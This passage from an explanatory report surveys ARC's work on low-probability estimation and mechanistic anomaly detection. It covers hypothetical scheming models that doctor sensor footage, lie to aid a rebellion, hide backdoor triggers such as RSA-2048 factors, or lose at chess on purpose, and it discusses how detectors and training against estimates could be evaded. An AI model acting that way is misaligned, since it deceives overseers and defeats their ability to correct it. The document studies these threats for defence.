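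ARC supports the MSP by arguing that anything sampling can detect must have a cause that an explanation could describe. Suppose a naive estimate is that a circuit with 100 true-or-false inputs outputs 1 half the time, but the real figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the cause is that several gates reuse the same inputs, π can describe the resulting correlations. If only the first ten inputs matter, π can include that fact, and G can run all 1,024 combinations of them. If G had time for only 512 combinations, it would assume that half of the rest output 1 and still do slightly better than sampling.

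An estimator can match sampling and still miss rare catastrophes. If an event has probability 10⁻⁹ and the budget is a million samples, the error condition allows a squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵. An estimator that always outputs zero would have a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸, so it would meet the condition without ever detecting a danger. The safety case for the MSP therefore depends on ARC's further hope that a mechanistic estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

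Developers also need a way to find π. ARC's "train and explain" version pairs each training algorithm with an explaining algorithm that sees the same random choices and builds π alongside the network. The explaining algorithm may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

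### Results on random networks

ARC began with problems that involve no training and therefore need no explanation. In one, G receives k random directions in n-dimensional space. Each direction divides the space into two halves, and G must estimate what fraction of the space lies on the chosen side of every division. The presumption of independence gives 2⁻ᵏ, which G must correct for the particular directions it received. ARC's algorithm adds the half-spaces one at a time and simplifies the result to a low-degree polynomial after each step to keep the calculation manageable.

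The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends this approach to other averages of products of random functions, such as counting the solutions to a random logical formula. After each step, the algorithms keep the information most likely to matter when the remaining factors are included. They roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, except on the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of a random grid of 0s and 1s, where they are further behind.

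In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published a more important result in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and applies a simple function to the results. Their default function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They drew the weights and inputs from Gaussian distributions (bell curves). Given a particular network's weights, their algorithm estimates the network's average output over all inputs without running it.

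The method is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian. Ignoring relationships between variables can make an estimate wrong even in tiny circuits. If a, b and c are fair coin flips, treating the two halves of (a AND b) AND (b AND c) as independent gives a 1/16 chance of TRUE. The actual chance is 1/8, because both halves depend on b.

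The algorithm works through the network in order:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
2. At each layer of weights, it calculates how the weights change the cumulants.
3. At each ReLU, it uses a polynomial approximation to update the cumulants, and keeps them only up to some maximum order K.
4. After the last layer, it returns the estimated mean.

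The algorithm's accuracy depends heavily on which terms it drops. Covariances between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, but a neuron's own variance doesn't, so the algorithm needs special handling for terms that involve the same neuron more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this handling and a related correction, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

For a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the best version is provably faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. In experiments at width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because ARC hasn't seriously tried to optimise them for hardware.

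In the experiment most relevant to catastrophes, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU of a four-layer network with a test for whether a value exceeded 3. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. It still beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about 1 in 57 million. Sampling with the same amount of compute is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695.

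They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### A contest to improve the method

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to find better algorithms for random MLPs. Contestants could use sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions, hosted the contest. The first prize round began in June 2026 with networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026).

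Sampling did better than ARC had hoped in that round. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one entrant reported that their analytic estimator scored worse than plain random sampling, while their improved sampler scored 23 times better.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the entries, describes samplers that average over about 66,000 carefully spaced inputs and skip neurons that never fire. It also describes a new mechanistic estimator that had 77% less error than ARC's third-order method at layer 32, but still about eight times the error of structured sampling. Another entry used a mechanistic estimate of the first nine layers to correct a sampler, which reduced the sampler's final error by 17.6%.

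For the second round, the organisers switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error depends on depth divided by width, and the change lowered this ratio from 1/8 to 1/64. 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that a third-order cumulant method ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

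Many contestants tried to find a good mechanistic estimator for deep random networks, with AI help allowed and prize money on offer, but the best samplers still won the first round. This is some evidence that even ARC's starting point is harder than it expected, though it doesn't refute the MSP, which only says that such an estimator exists. The winning samplers also wouldn't help much against a scheming model, because they rely on the inputs they try being representative.

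### From random networks to trained ones

Random networks are very different from the models ARC ultimately cares about. Their inputs are noise and the quantity to estimate is usually a simple average, whereas a language model receives text written by people and might cause a catastrophe through a long series of actions. A language model has also learned a great deal, while random networks have no learned structure to explain, so success on them is little evidence about whether the explanation π would work.

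The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the estimator's advice after each training step, which ARC expects to be much harder. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants matter most, but training can make particular higher-order ones important, and the advice would have to identify them.

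By late 2025, ARC had made substantial progress on trained networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights, but it hadn't solved the problem. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC discusses three of them in detail and fully understands the smallest but not the largest.

Winer's 2026 pipeline includes this step, since the structure ARC records during training would become the estimator's advice. The other ingredients he lists include a way to handle real data and a definition of what to align the model to.

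Winer argues that ARC can learn about real data from samples as long as its analysis of the model is mechanistic. Sampling is the only way to learn, for example, how often people ask for homework help. He says the rule against trusting samples doesn't apply to this data because training has optimised the model to look good, and possibly to fool people, while nobody has optimised nature that way. He makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data.

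For example, suppose inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 0, and the model fails whenever the input exceeds 4. This happens about once in 31,600 inputs, so 1,000 samples will probably contain no failures. But the samples determine the mean to within about 0.03, which is enough to calculate the failure rate to within roughly 13%. This works only if the inputs follow a bell curve. If extreme inputs are more common than that, the estimate could be far too low, and 1,000 samples might not reveal the problem.

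Even less attention has gone to defining what an AI should be aligned to. Winer says the function for scoring outcomes can be slow and impractical, as long as it is mathematically well defined. He favours an AI that helps users according to their current preferences and leaves hard questions to their future selves. The function would have to distinguish actions that improve the world from actions that only persuade the user it has improved. ARC has no such function and, according to Winer, won't be able to test candidates for years. Without one, a developer could still train against a narrower catastrophe detector, but the estimate would cover only the outcomes that detector flags.

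### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi doubts that LPE can work on realistic questions. His example is estimating the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. When he wrote this, the 2024 experiment was one of ARC's only two results on LPE. ARC has since shown that it can estimate the probability of rare events in some networks much better than sampling does, but those networks are untrained, so ARC is still far from being able to handle his example.

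He also points out that some correlations exist only in the data. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But if one in a hundred prompts with the first property also had the other two, the true probability would be 2 in a million, 250,000 times higher. The 10,000 samples would almost certainly not show this correlation. Winer's plan to learn about the data from samples helps with common patterns, but not with rare combinations like this one unless some simpler fact about the data predicts them.

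ARC replied that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, the explanation should include this; otherwise, ARC doesn't need to know it either. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it rules out most everyday uses. A model probably hasn't learned how often random prompts will set off its own strange behaviour, so a company that wants to know the model's real failure rate needs better information than the model has.

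The alternative is to train the model to lower the estimate, without claiming that the estimate equals the real risk. An attacker would look for input distributions D with a high estimated probability of catastrophe. Matolcsi thinks this could be promising, even with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. But the attacker would have to describe a complicated distribution of realistic inputs and predict that the model might misbehave somewhere in it, without being able to give an example. The estimates would also have to be reliable enough that training doesn't teach the model to exploit their errors.

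A scheming model could make the attacker's job harder still by choosing its trigger carefully. In an example from Christiano, the model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. It can check the factors by multiplying them, so nobody can fake the signal. Guesses at the factors drawn from a distribution would be right less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries. Even a perfect estimator would therefore give a negligible estimate of the risk, and the effect of training against it would be too small to distinguish from noise.

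ARC acknowledges this problem and says that D must be able to include distributions nobody can feasibly sample from, such as "pairs of primes whose product is RSA-2048". A mechanistic estimator doesn't need samples, so it could in principle analyse the model on such inputs without factoring the number. But ARC has not demonstrated such an estimator, and the attacker would still have to find the right definition.

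Matolcsi found the standard of knowing "as well as the model does" unclear for explanations, and it is equally unclear for probabilities. It might refer to probabilities that training embedded in the weights, but after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what those were. Or it might refer to the probability that a scheming model assigns to seeing its signal. ARC would then face the ELK problem, because it would have to extract a belief that the model would conceal.

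In Winer's somewhat clearer version of the standard, whenever training adds a fact to the model, the explaining algorithm should add the same fact to the estimator's advice. If the model's plan relied on chemistry that people don't know, the estimator would have that chemistry too. ARC can test this by checking whether the advice is enough to predict what a trained network does. So far, ARC hasn't managed this even for the largest AlgZoo network it has described.

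## Detecting when a model acts for an unusual reason

If the vault AI doctors the camera footage after a theft, a catastrophe detector that relies on the footage will miss the theft. Training against an LPE estimate could even teach the AI to doctor footage more often. ARC hopes to use mechanism distinction to handle cases where a detector is fooled.

Language models already produce similar outputs by different mechanisms. For example, a character in a story may get a factual question wrong because the model lacks the information to answer it, or because the model has the information but is writing a character who doesn't know the answer. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, in which Christiano set out MAD in November 2022, lists these two causes as one of several pairs that researchers could try to tell apart.

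### The normal reason for a safe diamond

In the vault example, MAD examines a model that predicts what the cameras will show after the AI takes some set of actions. It has three steps:

1. People collect trusted cases, in which the cameras show the diamond and they are sure that nobody tampered with anything.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation, π, of why the model predicts images of a safe diamond in those cases.
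3. Whenever the model predicts such images in a new case, the algorithm checks whether π covers that prediction too. If it doesn't, MAD flags the case.

If the model contains detailed physics, the explanation π might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the images stay the same, but π no longer explains them. Christiano thinks π would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. The arrangement normally survives because it resists small disturbances, but the robber caused a huge disturbance and engineered the result to look the same.

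Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) looks for unusual processing inside a model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Unusual processing can occur on an ordinary-looking input, and a strange input doesn't always cause it.

A few cases of tampering might slip into the trusted set, and π would then include tampering as one of its reasons. ARC proposed handling this by choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of tampered cases. The algorithm considers every part of π that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour. MAD flags the new case if any of these parts does not explain it.

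For example, suppose the diamond looks safe in the trusted cases because nobody tried to steal it (90%), because the AI stopped a robber (9.99%), or because of tampering (0.01%). If ε is 0.1%, a part of π must account for at least 99.9% of these cases. A part that leaves out tampering accounts for 99.99%, so MAD flags any new case of tampering. A part that leaves out stopped robberies accounts for only 90.01%, so MAD accepts a new case where the AI stops a robber. But if stopped robberies made up only 0.05% of the trusted cases, MAD would flag those as well.

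### The same test as a calculation

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) restated MAD using a hypothetical algorithm G. G(Y | Π) is its best estimate of a quantity Y, given a set of arguments Π. For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no arguments, G should return 90, an average of 4.5 for each of the 20 digits. A proof that the first digit is 5 should change the estimate to 90.5, and proofs of all 20 digits' values should change it to the true total, 78.

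For MAD, let M be the network, D the distribution of trusted inputs, and L(x, M(x)) the loss on input x, which is low when the output looks good. The calculation is:

1. Find arguments Π for which G(E[L(x, M(x))] | Π) is low, with x drawn from D.
2. Take a new input x* on which the actual loss is low, and calculate G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π).
3. Flag x* if this estimate is high.

Without any arguments, G should estimate that M does as badly as an untrained network, so a low estimated loss in the first step means that Π captures why M does well on trusted inputs. If G's estimate for x* is still high but M's actual loss there is low, M must have done well for some other reason. One example in the paper is a financial assistant that normally gets a low loss by making good investments, but on x* gets a low loss by laundering money in a way that L does not detect. MAD could still catch this by examining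 why L gave a good score.

Nobody has built G. Christiano and colleagues tried to narrow down what G should be by requiring that it can't predict its own errors, but they found no formal version of this requirement that satisfied them. The formulas therefore describe precisely what an algorithm should do, but such an algorithm may not exist.

### A model that turns on its operators

MAD might also help with alignment robustness. In Christiano's example, a model trained to predict videos has the goal of increasing the number of paperclips in the world. During training it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, but after release it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. In training, its answers vary with its beliefs about the videos, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. During the rebellion, its answers vary for strategic reasons, and MAD might detect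 the difference.

The developer could then shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC acknowledges that this wouldn't be enough if even a brief shutdown caused a catastrophe, or if people couldn't judge the flagged case correctly.

Vikrant Varma raised a difficulty in the comments on the forum version, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (paulfchristiano, 2022). If deceptive reasoning is part of why the model behaves well in training, the explanation π will include that reasoning, so a betrayal could look normal. Christiano replied that MAD also considers smaller parts of π. If the model always decides in training to tell the truth, one of these parts can replace the decision with a constant, "tell the truth". That part still explains the training behaviour but can't explain a lie, so MAD flags it.

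Matolcsi has a similar worry. A schemer always does whatever best helps it gain power in the long run, so in one sense it betrays people for the same reason it used to help them. A narrow definition of the usual reason would catch the betrayal but cause many false alarms, while a broad one would miss it. He never understood why ARC believes a good dividing line has to exist.

Christiano's reply seems right for a model that has always made the same decision in training. It is weaker if, as Matolcsi suggests, the model was already taking small, unnoticed subversive actions, because the constant would then fail to explain some of the trusted cases. Unless those cases were rarer than ε, every acceptable part of π would have to include the decision to subvert, and MAD might accept a later betrayal.

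### When a slow model defines the right answer

In safe distillation, a developer has a slow model that it trusts and a fast model that it doesn't, and both give similar answers on the training inputs. The task is to use the fast model's internal computation to predict the slow model's answer to a new input without running the slow model. The slow model defines the right answer, so the task avoids the question of what counts as a usual reason.

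The arguments Π explain why the two models agree in training. G estimates the slow model's answer on a new input from Π and a record of what the fast model computed. If the reason the models agreed in training doesn't extend to that input, the estimate may differ from the fast model's answer. ARC regards this problem as easier than MAD, and any solution to MAD would have to solve it too.

Matolcsi doubts that the slow model helps much. In his example, the fast model is a strong chess AI and the slow one is minimax, which finds the best move by working through every possible continuation. Minimax takes exponential time, but it defines the right answer perfectly. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the minimax search. He therefore doesn't see how anyone could use the agreement between their moves to detect the AI losing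 on purpose.

An explanation might not need such a match. It could rely on facts about chess, such as that a player who is a queen ahead usually wins. But ARC would then have to derive those facts or accept them as empirical regularities, and safe distillation was supposed to make the problem more precise than that. Matolcsi expects the same trouble with a fast model that answers immediately and a slow one that reasons at length or searches the web. He reports that most of ARC's theoretical work during his time there assumed access to a slow, reliable model or detector, and that ARC had not yet formed concrete plans for the general case.

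### What a defender can guarantee

ARC has proved theorems about a related problem. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, using the following game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that labels each input 0 or 1.
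2. Chance selects a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f*, which disagrees with f on x* but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A defender receives either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, and must work out which.

In the analogy, f is a cooperative model, f* is a scheming one, and x* is an input on which f* misbehaves. The defender sees the function's full description.

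With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of error is at most proportional to dε. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the allowed functions can label in every possible combination. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from a small sample of the given function's labels, then takes the majority vote of these new functions on the suspicious input. A rare backdoor seldom affects the samples, so the vote usually recovers the original label. If the given function's label differs from the vote, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger.

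An efficient defender can do this for any efficiently learnable class of functions. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against all circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can obfuscate the backdoor.

Decision trees with uniformly random inputs allow a defence that looks more like MAD. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the final label. To disagree with f on very few inputs, f* usually has to send the trigger to a very deep leaf. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 30 with probability 1 in 2³⁰, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million gets that deep. The defender rejects any input whose leaf is too deep, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

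Looking for improbable internal events doesn't always work, though. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor that only one input triggers. Yet when the formula's inputs are random, every combination of inputs to each gate occurs with probability at least 1/8. A defender might have to rewrite the formula to see anything unusual.

The analogy is also loose because the attacker has to handle a randomly chosen trigger. Defence is impossible in general without this condition, and a scheming model need not meet it. Christiano and colleagues also distrust learning-based defences here, since a similar learning process could have produced the scheming. On the other hand, a developer can watch the whole of training, which may make detection easier. In the paper's obfuscated example, a defender with the secret key used to build the function could easily find the trigger.

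Christiano has also asked whether there is always an efficient test for telling two mechanisms apart. One of his examples is a check of whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. They do whenever n is prime, but also for some rare composite numbers, such as 561. The check can succeed for two different reasons, and fast algorithms can distinguish them. In 2022 he knew of no clear case without such a test, although obfuscation could make the test hard to find.

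### Experiments on quirky models

Other researchers have tested simple detectors on "quirky" language models, which Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. These models are trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. Each detector is trained only on easy Alice questions and must then pick out the Bob questions from a harder set.

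In the original prompts, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by noticing a different name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 for normal prompts and 16 for anomalous ones, and tested the detectors on names they hadn't seen in training. This made detection harder on most tasks, and no detector worked across all models and tasks.

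| Task | Mistral 7B, average (best) | Llama 3.1 8B, average (best) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86% (100%) | 93% (100%) |
| Squaring | 96% (98%) | 97% (100%) |
| City populations | 91% (99%) | 49% (58%) |
| Sentiment | 49% (76%) | 53% (74%) |

The percentages are AUROC scores for the range of detectors tried. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. The city questions were accidentally flawed because the correct answers switched from "true" on easy questions to "false" on hard ones. Sentiment had no such flaw, and both models had learned the quirk, but the average detector was still close to guessing.

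The best detector averaged 94% on Mistral and 79% on Llama, but it also used unlabelled test cases, some of them anomalous. Detectors that used only trusted cases did no better than 85% on Mistral and 76% on Llama. These lower figures are more relevant to a scheming model, because a developer may need to catch its first betrayal.

Most of these detectors treat a network's activations as a point and measure its distance from the points for trusted cases. They don't explain how the activations produce the output, and such an explanation is the core of ARC's proposal. A point may be far away just because the prompt contains a new name, or close even though one small component has changed the answer. Some of Johnston and colleagues' detectors come slightly closer to ARC's idea by estimating how much each part of the network affects the answer. These performed worse overall but sometimes beat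 chance in cases where the activation-based detectors couldn't. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for or against MAD as ARC conceives it.

### Good outcomes for new reasons

A perfect MAD algorithm could still raise false alarms whenever an AI does something both new and good. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond falls back into place. He finds it hard to believe that any definition based on trusted cases without nanobots would class this defense as usual but sensor tampering as unusual.

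ARC's researchers agreed some false alarms were likely, but most expected them only in outlandish situations. Matolcsi thought even a new type of drill might trigger one. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, because there was no working algorithm to examine.

In 2022, a commenter called Vaniver made the related point that nobody can check that a new drug cures cancer "for the normal reason" if no earlier drug has cured it. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason, but needn't *remain healthy* for the normal reason.

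To distinguish protecting the diamond from tampering with the sensors, MAD has to identify the point in the chain of causes where the diamond is safe. Christiano suggested using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, its safety causes both sensors to give good readings, no matter how the AI protects it. A tamperer has to influence each sensor separately. The algorithm would look for a part of π that explains each reading in the new case but not why the readings agree, and would flag the case if it found one. A new defence should pass, because any explanation of the agreement in the trusted cases already depends on the diamond being safe.

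ARC later developed a related idea, which Matolcsi calls the fragility of sensor tampering. Deleting half of an honest AI's actions may let the robber escape with the diamond, but all the cameras will then show that it is gone. Deleting half of a tampering AI's actions may instead leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. If a model can predict the results of partial plans, such contradictions in its predictions could reveal tampering.

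Matolcsi thinks this is clever and might sometimes be useful, but he sees several ways for it to fail:

- **Too many partial plans.** A plan with 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ subsets. He expects that an efficient search could probably deal with this.
- **Hired helpers.** The AI might pay people to tamper with every camera, or build another AI to do it. Deleting the payment leaves all the cameras honest, and keeping it leaves them all doctored, so no contradiction appears.
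- **A robber who also tampers.** An honest AI may have to defend each camera from the robber. Deleting half of its actions leaves some cameras exposed, the evidence becomes contradictory, and MAD flags an AI that was doing its job.

For hired helpers, ARC might delete parts of the explanation instead of actions, such as the fact that the helpers will doctor the second camera. This again relies on teleological explanations, because the helpers act on the AI's goals. Matolcsi also couldn't tell what should happen if someone deleted a fact like "gravity is constant", which an explanation of honest protection would also need. He says he may have misunderstood the proposal. ARC acknowledges the problem of the tampering robber but had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

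The robber is probably the more serious problem, because an AI that guards something valuable should expect attacks on its sensors. Matolcsi supports experiments that disturb an AI's inputs or activations and look for signs of deception, but he doesn't see why these experiments need heuristic explanations.

### MAD in 2026

In late 2022, ARC was spending about a third of its research effort on how to detect anomalies once it had explanations. Ramana Kumar objected in a comment on Paul Christiano's post that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is unsafe even though the usual explanation for why the diamond looks safe still applies, and he thought these conditions contradicted each other. Christiano agreed that nobody could settle such questions confidently without a satisfactory definition of a heuristic argument.

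ARC still has no such definition. Winer wrote on ARC's blog in 2026 that nobody has turned MAD into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone given serious evidence for it. He can't describe how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues are still optimistic. ARC has mostly set MAD aside while it tries to understand why models achieve a low loss at all.

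Christiano wrote on his return in August 2026 that he still believes mechanistic explanations will help developers define training objectives in terms of what causes their observations. In the vault example, such an objective could reward the AI for images of a diamond only when a real diamond causes them. He hasn't developed this idea much recently because he thinks the main bottleneck is finding explanations at all. If he is right, ARC loses little by leaving MAD aside for now. However, its main route to ELK is hardly more precise than in 2022.
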